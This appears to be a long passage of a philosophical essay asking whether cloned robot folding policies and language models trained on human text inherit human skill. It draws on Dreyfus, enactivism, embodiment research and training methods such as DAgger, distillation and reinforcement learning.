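The best reply is that a policy can learn an operator's standards along with the operator's responses. In a suggestive case, Allshire and colleagues trained a shirt-folding policy with a label identifying the operator who made each recording. The policy completed eight of ten folds when run with a proficient operator's label and five of ten with the label of a slower, less careful operator. Under the proficient operator's label, it often flattened a partly folded shirt and started again. Allshire and colleagues suggest that this operator had been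 stricter about when a fold was good enough to continue.

If so, even plain cloning can pass on part of the operators' standard. But the policy could also have refolded the shirt because it misjudged which stage it had reached. In another of their tests, the policy started from a half-folded shirt and wrongly flattened it again in five of ten trials, often after finishing the fold. This stopped when a separate network supplied the current stage. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by giving the robot finished folds of varying neatness and checking whether it redoes only the bad ones.

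Larchenko's simulated policy is a stronger counterexample to the view that the standard stays with the human. It contained a running estimate of how well the fold was going, which affected the robot's next movement. This is a fair functional match for Dreyfus's sensitivity to deviation, whether or not the robot feels any tension. The organizers had decided what counted as folded, but an apprentice also gets her first idea of a good fold from someone else. After training, the network could apply the standard to garments it had never seen without human help. The view therefore seems right about DAgger by itself, but too strong as a claim about every policy that starts out as a clone.

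### Is correction an apprenticeship?

Polanyi's apprentice learns partly by practicing while a master watches, and a robot trained by correction seems to do the same. It makes its own mistakes while folding, and the operator steps in when they occur. Correction also seems closer to what Ryle calls training than to drill, because it responds to what the particular learner did.

But in DAgger the policy doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions. The dataset records the situation the robot ended up in and what the expert would do next, but not the action that got the robot there. If someone else had steered the robot into exactly the same situations, the dataset and the next policy would be the same. Noise injection comes close to this, and in simulation it has worked about as well as consulting the expert repeatedly. An apprentice who finds a wrinkle can connect it with the way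 she pulled the cloth, but in DAgger only the operator can make that connection. DAgger resembles apprenticeship mostly in how the teacher fits her lessons to this pupil's mistakes.

Learning from reward changes this verdict more than the other methods do. Training now uses both the robot's own action and its result, so it matters that the robot was the one acting. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, the operator indicates only whether the attempt succeeded, and no longer how to hold the marker, so the training algorithm has to determine which movements to change. The policy can also outperform the operator. By the time Larchenko had built a tool for correcting the simulated robot by teleoperation, the policy folded cloth better than Larchenko could with that tool, although teleoperating cloth in a simulator is hard.

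Reinforcement learning thus meets Dreyfus's condition that a performer refine its responses through its own successes and failures, at least while training continues. But it doesn't replace what the robot learned from people. Zhu and colleagues saw little improvement when the cloned policy succeeded in fewer than about 20% of trials, and consistent improvement only above about 50%. People also choose which result earns the reward. A robot rewarded for getting the sleeves and hem the right distance apart gets nothing extra for straightening a collar that the test doesn't measure.

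## Whether coping needs a body, needs and a world of one's own

A robot trained to straighten collars loses nothing if a collar stays crooked. It will never wear the shirt, and it has no reputation to protect. Philosophers in Dreyfus's tradition can argue that such a robot doesn't cope at all, however well it folds:

1. To cope is to respond to solicitations, the features of a situation that call for a particular response from a performer.
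2. What solicits a performer depends on her body, her needs and her upbringing in a culture.
3. A clone lacks a human body, human needs and a human upbringing, and it has nothing of its own to take their place.
4. Therefore a clone doesn't cope, and it can't have inherited its operators' coping.

Anyone who thinks a clone can cope has to reject one of the three premises. If a solicitation is by definition a felt pull, the first premise makes the dispute about whether clones are conscious, which folding experiments can't settle. The argument is easier to test if a solicitation is whatever makes some responses appropriate for a particular performer and others inappropriate. On that definition, the premises suggest that a machine without the right body and needs will respond to the wrong features of a situation.

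### Three constraints on generalization

Dreyfus supports the second premise with the problem of similarity. Examples alone don't settle which resemblances matter, yet people mostly generalize from them in the same way. In *Intelligence without representation*, he suggests three constraints that might explain why.

- **Brain structure.** People are born with some ways of grouping what they perceive. A shirt looks the same size when someone carries it across the room, although its image on the eye shrinks.
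- **The order and frequency of experience.** Things within reach get a child's attention early and often, so how one can grip them becomes an obvious way for things to be alike.
- **Shared satisfactions.** People come to treat situations as similar if the same response to them brings satisfaction. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a researcher defines success.

In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus adds that this satisfaction is mainly the sense of equilibrium that comes with maximal grip, rather than pleasure. He concludes that networks won't acquire human skills until someone puts them into robots with bodies like ours.

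Dreyfus later argued that having a body was not enough. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) discusses Walter Freeman's finding that when a rabbit sniffs something, the pattern of activity in its brain reflects what the smell means to the rabbit rather than the smell itself. Dreyfus thought that even a good model of such a brain would not respond to what matters to people unless engineers also modeled a body very like ours, with "our needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving, cultural background", and he saw no chance of anyone doing this.

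His reason was that almost anything can become relevant. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, but when the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod decides the race. An experienced bettor who hears of the allergy sees that it matters, even though no one could have listed every such fact for her in advance.

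Dreyfus concedes that a being with no body could master chess, which weakens the second premise. Such a being would only need some way to take in a position and some way to change it by acting. Dreyfus adds that Merleau-Ponty cared more about the body's capacity to act than about its shape. Folding a shirt surely requires more of a body than chess does, but how much more is an open question.

An example from baseball suggests that coping doesn't always need a human body. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, describes how an outfielder can catch a fly ball without calculating where it will land. She runs so that the ball seems to move through her field of view at a constant rate, which brings her to the right spot in time. She needs eyes and the ability to run, but a robot could use the same method with a camera and wheels.

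### Meaning and staying alive

Enactivists, who hold that a living thing's own activity gives its surroundings their meaning, offer a different argument for the second premise. Ward summarizes its core, and the philosopher Evan Thompson develops it at length in *Mind in Life* (2007). Chemically, sugar is just a molecule, but it is food for a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart unless it keeps taking sugar in. Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that organisms regulate themselves before they are in mortal danger, so conditions can be better or worse for them, not just survivable or fatal.

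A robot arm doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, even if it is switched off for a month. A mobile robot may return to its charger when its battery runs low, but a flat battery doesn't destroy it. On the enactivist view, this means that nothing is good or bad for the robot itself, so a slipping sleeve is a problem only for the people who want the shirt folded.

Even if this view of meaning is right, it may have no consequences for skill. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Tom Froese and Shigeru Taguchi (2019) accept that things matter to living beings because their existence is precarious. But they point out that if physical processes fully determine what an organism does, it is unclear how meaning could make any difference to its behavior. To solve this, they suppose that living bodies are not fully deterministic, which is a lot to assume. Without a solution like this,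 a robot for which nothing has meaning might do everything a skilled person does. Enactivists could still refuse to call this coping, but they couldn't predict that the robot would fold worse than the person.

### Does a clone lack a body?

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that robots run by large learned models are only weakly embodied, because their bodies contribute so little to what they do. This gives some support to the third premise, which may seem odd given that the clone controls two arms, two grippers and three cameras. In a strongly embodied system, the body does some of the controller's work. For example, engineers have built legged machines that can walk down a slope with no motors or sensors. Similarly, the facets of a house fly's eye are more closely spaced toward the front, which lets the same simple circuit detect motion across the whole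 eye.

Hoffmann and Patni reviewed work from 2022 to 2024, when many models commanded only the gripper's position and whether it was open, three to ten times a second. Part of their criticism no longer applies to systems like Hugging Face's, which sends commands to every joint thirty times a second. That robot's body also contributes, since its motors and the table produce the force that flattens a crease. But the robot has no sense of touch, and it can't react to new images while it carries out a chunk of planned actions.

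Hoffmann and Patni also object to how the robot learns. Because someone else decides where a robot goes under teleoperation, they compare it to the passive kitten in a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. The kittens were raised in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum, where one kitten walked around and its movements pulled a second along in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could place their paws by sight and avoid a visual cliff.

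They note an important difference: the robot's recordings include the motor commands, whereas the passive kitten never had access to the other kitten's. They also allow that an operator's coordination of seeing and moving can pass to the robot, provided that both see the scene from a similar viewpoint. This concedes a lot, because an operator who has learned to pinch cloth with two-jawed grippers is already responding to what this robot can do with the cloth. The clone then acts through the same arms, so it shares more of its teacher's body than most human apprentices do.

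### Human similarities at second hand

A clone might also benefit from Dreyfus's three constraints without being subject to them. Operators reach for a shirt's collar in the same way whether the shirt is striped or plain. A network trained to match their actions has to produce similar outputs for images of the two shirts, so it learns to treat them as alike. The operators' bodies and upbringing shaped this grouping, but the network can learn it from their actions alone.

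Each constraint leaves some trace in the data. Things within the grippers' reach appear often because operators work with what they can reach. The order in which a person would meet them is mostly lost because training normally shuffles the recordings. The operators' satisfaction affects where an episode ends, and a reviewer's satisfaction affects which episodes the company keeps. Policies lack innate brain structure, but many start from a network already trained on images people chose to take and captions they wrote, which may partly make up for the lack.

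This reply is limited because the recordings determine the groupings only for the scenes they contain, so a network may still find collars by their contrast with a white table. Dreyfus could therefore accept that the data carry human judgments of similarity and still expect the clone to go wrong in new situations. That expectation can be tested, and some of the best evidence comes from attempts to transfer a skill from one body to another.

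### Moving a skill to another robot

If a skill depends on the details of a body, the policy should do worse on a different robot, and many current policies do. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, Magassouba (2026) reports results for household tasks on five simulated arms that the policies had not trained on. π0.5 never succeeded, and the best earlier method averaged 33.0% success. Magassouba's policy averaged 80.2%, although it has only about 30,000 parameters and learned from 2,000 human demonstrations on a single simulated arm.

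In Magassouba's system, separate, pretrained programs locate the objects and break the instruction into steps. Instead of images, the policy receives the position and orientation of each object relative to the robot's hand, and it returns a movement of the hand. Each arm's controller then works out how to move the joints. A bowl ten centimeters in front of the hand therefore gives the policy the same input whichever arm the hand is on.

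This also helped with recovery. The policy still completed the task in 76% of trials when Magassouba made the robot miss a grasp, and in 56% when the robot dropped an object. An ordinary network of the same size, given the same information about the objects, completed it in 12% and 0%. Neither network was trained to recover. The policy probably recovered because, measured from the hand, a missed bowl is much like a bowl the robot hasn't tried to grasp yet, so the usual reach is also the right correction. The tests used exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

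The policy generalized well because it treated situations as similar when they were similar from the hand's point of view. This supports Dreyfus, who thought bodies provide that kind of similarity. But the results also count against him, because Magassouba built this similarity into the inputs and the policy didn't acquire it from a lifetime of reaching for things.

*PointPilot* (2026) transfers between robots in a related way, by predicting how the object should move and then computing commands for each robot. In simulation, its success rate at grabbing a roller fell from 98% on the ALOHA arms it had trained on to 79% on Piper arms, while that of a comparison policy, X-VLA, fell from 100% to 21%. In other cases, the main obstacle is how the robot looks to its own camera. *Cloak* (2026) hides the gripper from the wrist camera during training, and the resulting policy can control a five-fingered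 hand despite having trained only with a two-jawed gripper.

Hoffmann and Patni would not take such results as evidence that skill is independent of the body. They argue that transfer works when engineers reduce every robot to the position of its gripper, so that the differences between bodies hardly matter. Transfer can fail when those differences are important. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes a policy that learned to rotate a cube with a robot hand whose fingers have distinctive sideways joints. The policy failed almost completely on two other hands without equivalent joints.

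A person would probably find another way to turn the cube, and there is some evidence that large policies can also change their method. π0.7 folded shirts on industrial arms for which it had no folding data. Operators folding shirts with smaller robots had often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. It may have learned the vertical grip from other tasks it trained on with those arms, but it still applied that grip to folding, which people had shown it only on other robots.

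### Learning from human hands

Videos of people working with their bare hands are a harder test, because a hand differs from a gripper far more than one robot arm differs from another. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people do household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. The researchers used software to reconstruct the hand movements, then trained π0.5 on them as if they came from another robot, mixing in real robot data from the most similar task available. In each test, the robot had to handle something that appeared only in the human videos.

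| Task | What only the human videos showed | Score with robot data alone | Score with human videos added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

The egg-sorting result bears on the cultural part of the second premise. The robot already knew how to pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it put eggs of both colors in either carton. It learned which color went in which carton from five hours of watching people in videos. Their sorting rule was a convention, since nothing about the eggs or the gripper determines which carton is right. One rule is much less than a person learns by growing up in a culture, but the result shows that a machine can respond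 to a convention without having grown up with it.

The human videos helped only after varied training on robots. A network with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety, gained nothing from them. As the variety increased, the network's internal activity for human and robot scenes became more alike. A network can apparently learn to treat a hand and a gripper as similar through varied training, without having a hand. However, Kareer and colleagues measured this similarity by averaging the network's activity over each scene, which doesn't show whether the network groups situations as a person would.

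More human video doesn't improve every part of a skill. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. When they tested two kinds of policy on recordings from a real two-handed robot, errors in predicting where the wrist should go fell by about a fifth for both, but errors in fingertip position and wrist rotation showed no consistent improvement. Success on simulated tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 trials per policy, each gain could be due to chance, though both kinds improved.

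Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Tracking software makes errors that hide small finger movements, and a robot hand may need different adjustments from a human hand to keep hold of the same object. If the second reason is right, the body premise is true of an important part of skill. A robot can learn where to reach from almost anyone, because that depends mostly on the scene, but how to keep hold of something depends on the fingers doing it. Much of an operator's moment-to-moment coping goes into keeping hold. Other results are consistent with this explanation. Kareer and colleagues had to leave the opening and closing of the gripper out of the human data, and *EgoVLA* (2025), a policy pretrained on human video, still needed a moderate number of robot demonstrations before it could control a robot.

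These results count little against policies cloned from teleoperation, because those policies are trained on data from the robot's own fingers. They give a reason to prefer teleoperation to video for passing on the finer parts of a skill. They do little to test whether a performer must have needs, since none of the robots had any.

### Skill without caring

Paid operators can fold clothes skillfully even though they have no use for them, so an operator's needs can be quite remote from the task. But those needs are still her own, and they give her a reason to notice when something is wrong.

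People born unable to feel pain are a more informative case. They learn to walk, write and cook, but they often injure themselves without noticing. This suggests that a missing bodily signal impairs self-protection more than skill. The comparison with a robot is imperfect, because these people still get hungry and tired and care about what happens to them.

The best argument that coping requires needs comes from interruptions. Suppose a toddler grabs a sleeve as the gripper closes on it. The operator stops at once, although no one told her to, because she cares about the child's fingers. A clone trained only on recordings of people folding shirts alone may well carry on. Engineers could add recordings of operators stopping for children, but the next interruption might be a pin in the collar or a smell of burning from the next room. Dreyfus illustrated this difficulty with the allergic horse.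 Someone who cares about her own and other people's safety can respond to dangers no one listed for her.

A robot without needs of its own might still respond to the toddler because it has learned from many people what they treat as dangerous, just as it learned to sort eggs by color without preferring either arrangement. It would be relying on other people's concerns, which could go wrong where those people had no relevant experience. A new employee who follows her colleagues' safety habits before she understands them runs the same risk. On present evidence, skill at a fixed task doesn't seem to require needs, though caring does. No one yet knows whether a robot without needs could keep up with everything that might become relevant.

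Ward gives a reason not to separate skill from caring so neatly. Against Dreyfus, he argues that culture and reasoning change bodily skill itself, like chocolate baked into a cake rather than frosting on top. An operator who smooths a collar may be responding partly to how a shirt ought to look at an interview. If Ward is right, a clone that lacks this understanding doesn't have quite the same skill, even in its movements. But his view also implies that the operator's culture affects how she moves, so the recordings should capture some of it.

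### Giving a machine needs

Engineers could also try to make the third premise false by building robots with needs. Living bodies keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits that life requires, a process called homeostasis. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that also have to regulate their own condition to keep working. The robots would be built partly from soft materials full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and detect the damage. Man and Damasio think such a machine might have a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its actions similar to feeling.

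This would supply something like Dreyfus's third constraint, because success would no longer depend only on a researcher's definition. An enactivist might reply that a machine with replaceable skin and backed-up software is still not precarious in the way a bacterium is. This objection is somewhat convincing for a robot that technicians can always restore, but less so for one that has to keep itself running for years where no one can reach it.

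A robot's own needs would not make it care about what its operators care about. A pin in the collar would matter to it because the pin could tear its skin, but a coffee stain would not, because it does the robot no harm. The robot's needs might even lead it away from what the operators taught it, for example by making it avoid stiff fabrics that wear out its fingers. It could then be coping in Dreyfus's sense while having inherited less from its operators than an ordinary clone. To test whether needs improve skill, an experimenter could train two soft-skinned robots on the same recordings, let only one learn from damage to itself, and compare how they handle hazards that neither met in training.

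## The parallel with language models trained on human text

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Engineers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, using the log-likelihood form of behavior cloning. The text so far replaces the camera images and joint positions, and the writer's next token replaces the operator's next action.

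People with bodies, needs and a shared world produced the training data for both language models and cloned robot policies. Critics of language models and sceptics about cloned policies both argue that a network can learn to predict what such people do without acquiring the ability behind it. Engineers have also trained language models well beyond copying human text, so the comparison gives some idea of what further training can add.

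### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

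The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, and the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

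Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. A model trained only on text sees the expressions but not what speakers intended by them, and Bender and Koller argue that more text doesn't help.

When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that an emergency would expose the octopus. But Bender and Koller's argument covers only models trained on text alone. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs, from signals of whether a conversation succeeded, or from software tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. Many current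 models have had such training, so their success doesn't refute the argument.

A cloned robot policy also differs from the octopus because its training data pairs each recorded action with images of the cloth being handled. But the data doesn't record the operator's purpose. If she smooths the collar because the shirt is going in a shop window, the recording contains the smoothing and at most a short instruction.

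Bender and Koller also cite research on children that bears more directly on cloning. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. To learn a language, children seem to need someone who attends to the same things as they do. A network may not need this, since it can learn from far more examples than any child hears.

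### Speaking as taking part

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, take the enactivist view that language is something people do together. They regard text as a static record of that activity, and they object to the idea that a language is a complete thing that data could capture. On their view, a linguistic agent, someone who acts through language, must have a body, take part in exchanges with others, and have something to lose.

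Their main example is "algospeak", the coded language people use online to get past automatic moderation, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". When filters begin to detect these codes, people invent new ones. A model trained on last year's posts can learn last year's codes, and it can probably invent another if someone asks it to. But it has no post of its own that a filter might remove. This resembles the argument that coping requires needs, and it is a weak basis for prediction for the same reason, since a model could lack a reason to invent a code and still be able to invent one.

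*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly emphasizes that an infant learns language within a community whose world it shares, whereas a language model predicts which words are likely to come next in human text. A footnote says the point holds even after training on human ratings, which seems only partly right. Such training doesn't give the model an infant's upbringing, but it does change what the model computes, because the most highly rated answer is often not the most likely continuation.

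Recent critics who draw on Heidegger credit AI with more than Dreyfus did. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that neural networks can pick out what is relevant in a context, which Dreyfus thought rule-based programs could never do. Shakeri says they still lack what Heidegger called care, the way a person's own life is at stake for her in what she does. In Shakeri's view, a model can put 60% probability on one reading of a situation and 40% on another, but it can't recognize that some situations call for commitment rather than calculation. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation of the technology, not a prediction of which tasks a model will fail.

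Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call a model's meanings "flat" because its tokens refer only to other tokens. They predict that if a prompt says Aristotle learned about the heavens from Galileo, the model may explain how this shaped Aristotle's philosophy, even though it gives the right dates when asked when each man lived. They also expect models to have trouble with unfamiliar chains of causes, such as a television that won't turn on after someone spills coffee on the remote control.

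They concede that newer models are less likely to make the Aristotle mistake, but say that later training only masks the flatness. This makes their view hard to test, because no answer can count against it if errors are taken as evidence of flatness and correct answers as evidence of masking. A sceptic about robots would face the same problem if she treated every failed fold as proof that the clone can't cope and every recovery as a lucky imitation.

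### What it takes to predict

People who think a model can inherit abilities from text often argue that good prediction requires modeling whatever produced the text. Suppose a receipt lists three shirts at 19 euros each, followed by the word "total". A network that has only learned which numbers are common after "total" will usually be wrong. To predict well across millions of different receipts, it has to add the prices.

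In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could work out from the network's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The network had built something like the board because which moves are legal depends on the position.

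The experiment undermines the idea that the network learns only which tokens tend to appear together, though Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the model still doesn't know the game is played with discs on a table. For cloning, the result suggests that a policy may learn to track how a sleeve lies under the rest of the shirt if the operator's next movement depends on it. Training on prediction favors this only if no shortcut predicts the movement as well. Otherwise the policy may learn the shortcut, like the driving network that predicted braking from a light on the dashboard.

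*Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and adopts the linguist Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts. On this view, a language model does model language, and its faults come from modeling nothing else. The octopus did learn English but lacked experience of coconuts. The disagreement with Bender and Koller is then largely about how much the word "language" covers, and under either definition the octopus still can't help A with the bear.

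Critics may also be judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for this, "anthropofabulation". Linguists usually excuse a person's grammatical errors as lapses that reveal little about her competence, but may take a model's errors as proof that it has none. A fair test would give people and models the same task under matched conditions. For robots, that means comparing a cloned policy with operators controlling the same arms, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.7, rather than with someone folding laundry by hand.

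### Libraries, markets and recordings

A third position is that language models are not the kind of thing that can inherit an ability. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A market price summarizes many facts about production that the buyer doesn't need to know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter likewise draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

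The comparison extends to robots. Shalizi (2025), one of the four collaborators, writes that culture always passes between minds through some external form, such as words, diagrams or bodily practices. A teleoperation dataset is such a form, so one could describe a cloned policy as a new way of passing the operators' folding to whoever owns the robot.

But a library needs a reader to act on what it contains, whereas a policy handling a shirt must itself adapt the operators' movements to cloth they never saw. Farrell and colleagues treat robotics as a different case. They say some robotic systems try to find things out about a changing world, as people and animals do, though in 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from human abilities.

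Their account does predict that copying should be weakest in rare situations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* explains that a statistical model trained for good average performance trades accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones, and may give no sign that it has reached a rare one. Sun, Simchowitz and Song saw this tradeoff in robot policies that improved on average with longer training but got worse from difficult starting positions.

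### Cook Ding's knife

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that tacit skill is exactly what learning from examples captures. Cheng's model of skill is Cook Ding, who carves an ox in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut and therefore on the last angle of the wrist. No list of if-then rules could cover this, according to Cheng, but a network with continuously adjustable numbers can learn it. The argument runs as follows:

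1. Suppose people could write rules that fully described what a language model does.
2. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules like those engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing experts.
3. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
4. So no such rules exist, and a model's most valuable abilities are the ones that rules can't capture.

The third step is true of the expert systems people managed to build, but the argument works only if it is true of every possible set of rules. Dependence between variables isn't in itself an obstacle, since engineers routinely write equations for systems in which each correction depends on the last deviation. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, which Polanyi's account already supported, that a network can learn skills from examples even if no one has managed to state them.

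Cheng also compares a language model's pretraining to an apprenticeship in which the learner practices alone and the master tells him when he is wrong. The comparison leaves out that during pretraining the model predicts each token from what a person wrote, never from its own earlier guesses. An apprentice taught this way would have the master rearrange the shirt correctly after every move, so he would never see where his own mistakes led. Plain cloning has the same weakness.

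### Grading a model on its own text

On-policy distillation addresses this weakness by training a model on text it has written itself. "On-policy" means that the examples come from the learner's own behavior, and "distillation" means training a student model to match a teacher model, which is usually larger. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, took the idea from DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. At each position $n$, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, and training reduces

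$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\big)\right].$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $y_{<n}$ is the student's output so far, $L$ is the length of the answer, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the student is working out 17 × 6 and has reached the result. It gives "112" a probability of 0.6 and "102" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With the usual measure, this position contributes

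$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.4} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.6} \approx 0.70,$$

compared with zero if the two agreed. If the student then writes "112", the teacher has to continue from the mistake. A good teacher will make it likely that the next words point out the error, and the student can learn this recovery. A poor one will carry on with 112, so this method, like DAgger, is limited by how well the expert can recover.

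In early tests, small student models improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with older kinds of distillation, depending on the task. The method has since become common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten specialized teachers. The method also takes less computing than learning from reward. According to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a student reached 70% on a mathematics competition exam after 1,800 GPU hours, instead of 17,920.

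A weak student may go wrong so early that the teacher mostly comments on hopeless attempts. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had this problem when training models to fix software bugs over many steps. They returned to DAgger's original mixture, in which teacher and student share the turns and the student takes more of them as training proceeds. On a standard set of real bugs, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3%, compared with 23.4% after on-policy distillation, and an 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 26.2%.

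A teacher model is a far more convenient expert than a person. The pilot steering a drone that didn't respond to the joystick oversteered and reacted late. A language model can continue someone else's unfinished text from any point, thousands of times, without fatigue.

### Ratings and checkable answers

Distillation trains the student to imitate its teacher, so it is not an obvious way to surpass the teacher. Two other kinds of training score the model's answers without showing it a better one. In the first, people choose between answers, and engineers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The raters' standard therefore affects what the model writes, much as a strict operator's standard may have affected when a robot refolded a shirt.

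In the second, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. A common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version, training makes the steps of the two successes more likely, with a weight of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the steps of the six failures less likely, with a weight of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

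This kind of practice therefore requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, as Zhu and colleagues found with robot hands. Copying people is the usual way to get such a model. The table compares these methods with their closest counterparts in robotics.

| Training method | Who produces the attempt | Feedback | Counterpart in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | People | The writer's next token | Plain behavior cloning |
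| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities for every token | DAgger |
| The method of Li and colleagues | Student and teacher in turns | The teacher's choice at every turn | DAgger with a mixture of expert and policy |
| Reward for checkable answers | The student | One score for the whole attempt | Reinforcement learning after cloning |

### Where the parallel breaks

Writers delete their false starts from most published text, and readers can't tell where the writer paused. A teleoperation recording keeps the operator's hesitations and second grasps unless a reviewer removes them. But a writer addresses readers who aren't in the room, so she explains what she is talking about and often gives her reasons, while an operator's commands contain no explanation. Text may therefore give a network more of people's reasons, and recordings of movement may give it more of their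 moment-to-moment adjustments.

The result of a recorded action also depends on the cloth. An operator's command to close the gripper leads to a grasp if the fabric holds and to a dropped sleeve if it slips. When a language model writes a word, the only change is that the text gets one word longer. The worst results about compounding error depend on the learner being unable to predict how its actions change the situation, which a model that is only writing can always do. It loses this advantage when it works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. Li and colleagues chose DAgger for their bug-fixing models because one early mistake could derail all the later steps.

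Language models also benefit from using discrete tokens, because errors then compound far less in the worst case than Simchowitz and colleagues found with continuous movements. A language model's mistakes remain in the text it takes as input, whereas a folding policy may have no record of a missed grasp.

The largest practical difference is that a language model can practice faster and with less human help than a robot. A computer can generate thousands of answers to a mathematics problem at once and check them automatically. Hugging Face's robot, at 96 seconds a fold, could make at most 900 attempts in a day, and someone would have to crumple the shirt again after each one. Simulators speed this up, as they did for Larchenko, but simulated cloth only approximates real cloth.

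### Proofs no one had written

By late 2026, AI systems first trained to predict human text had proved mathematical statements that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. No one had written those proofs down, so the systems can't have been reciting them. The systems also differ from Block's conversation machine, because a programmer had already thought of each of its clever replies. The proofs are a difficult case for Ackermann and Emanuilov, who describe a model's reasoning as recycled traces of human reasoning. The individual steps may be familiar, but so are the steps in most human proofs, and much of the work is finding the right combination.

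The proofs alone don't show that the ability came from the text. Suppose a model trained only to predict text writes a correct proof of some statement once in 10,000 attempts. If a program can recognize a correct proof, the chance of finding one in 10,000 attempts is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. If one is found, the whole system has gone beyond its human sources, even though the model never practiced. If practice raises the model's success rate to one in ten, a few dozen attempts are enough.

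One can try to separate the two contributions by testing a model on the same problems before and after it learns from reward. Yang Yue and colleagues did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had a great many attempts. In those models, practice had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Models in 2026 are much stronger and receive more training, so the balance may have shifted. For a famous open problem, the comparison could be impossible to run because a model without the practice might need far too many attempts.

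The models most likely learned the concepts and methods of mathematics from human text, along with some ability to guess which step to try next, and then improved by practicing against a standard that people had made explicit. They needed both, because a model without human text would have had almost no successes to learn from, and if it had only copied people, nothing would have trained it to favor a valid argument over a common mistake. Starting with imitation evidently doesn't limit a learner to what its teachers could do.

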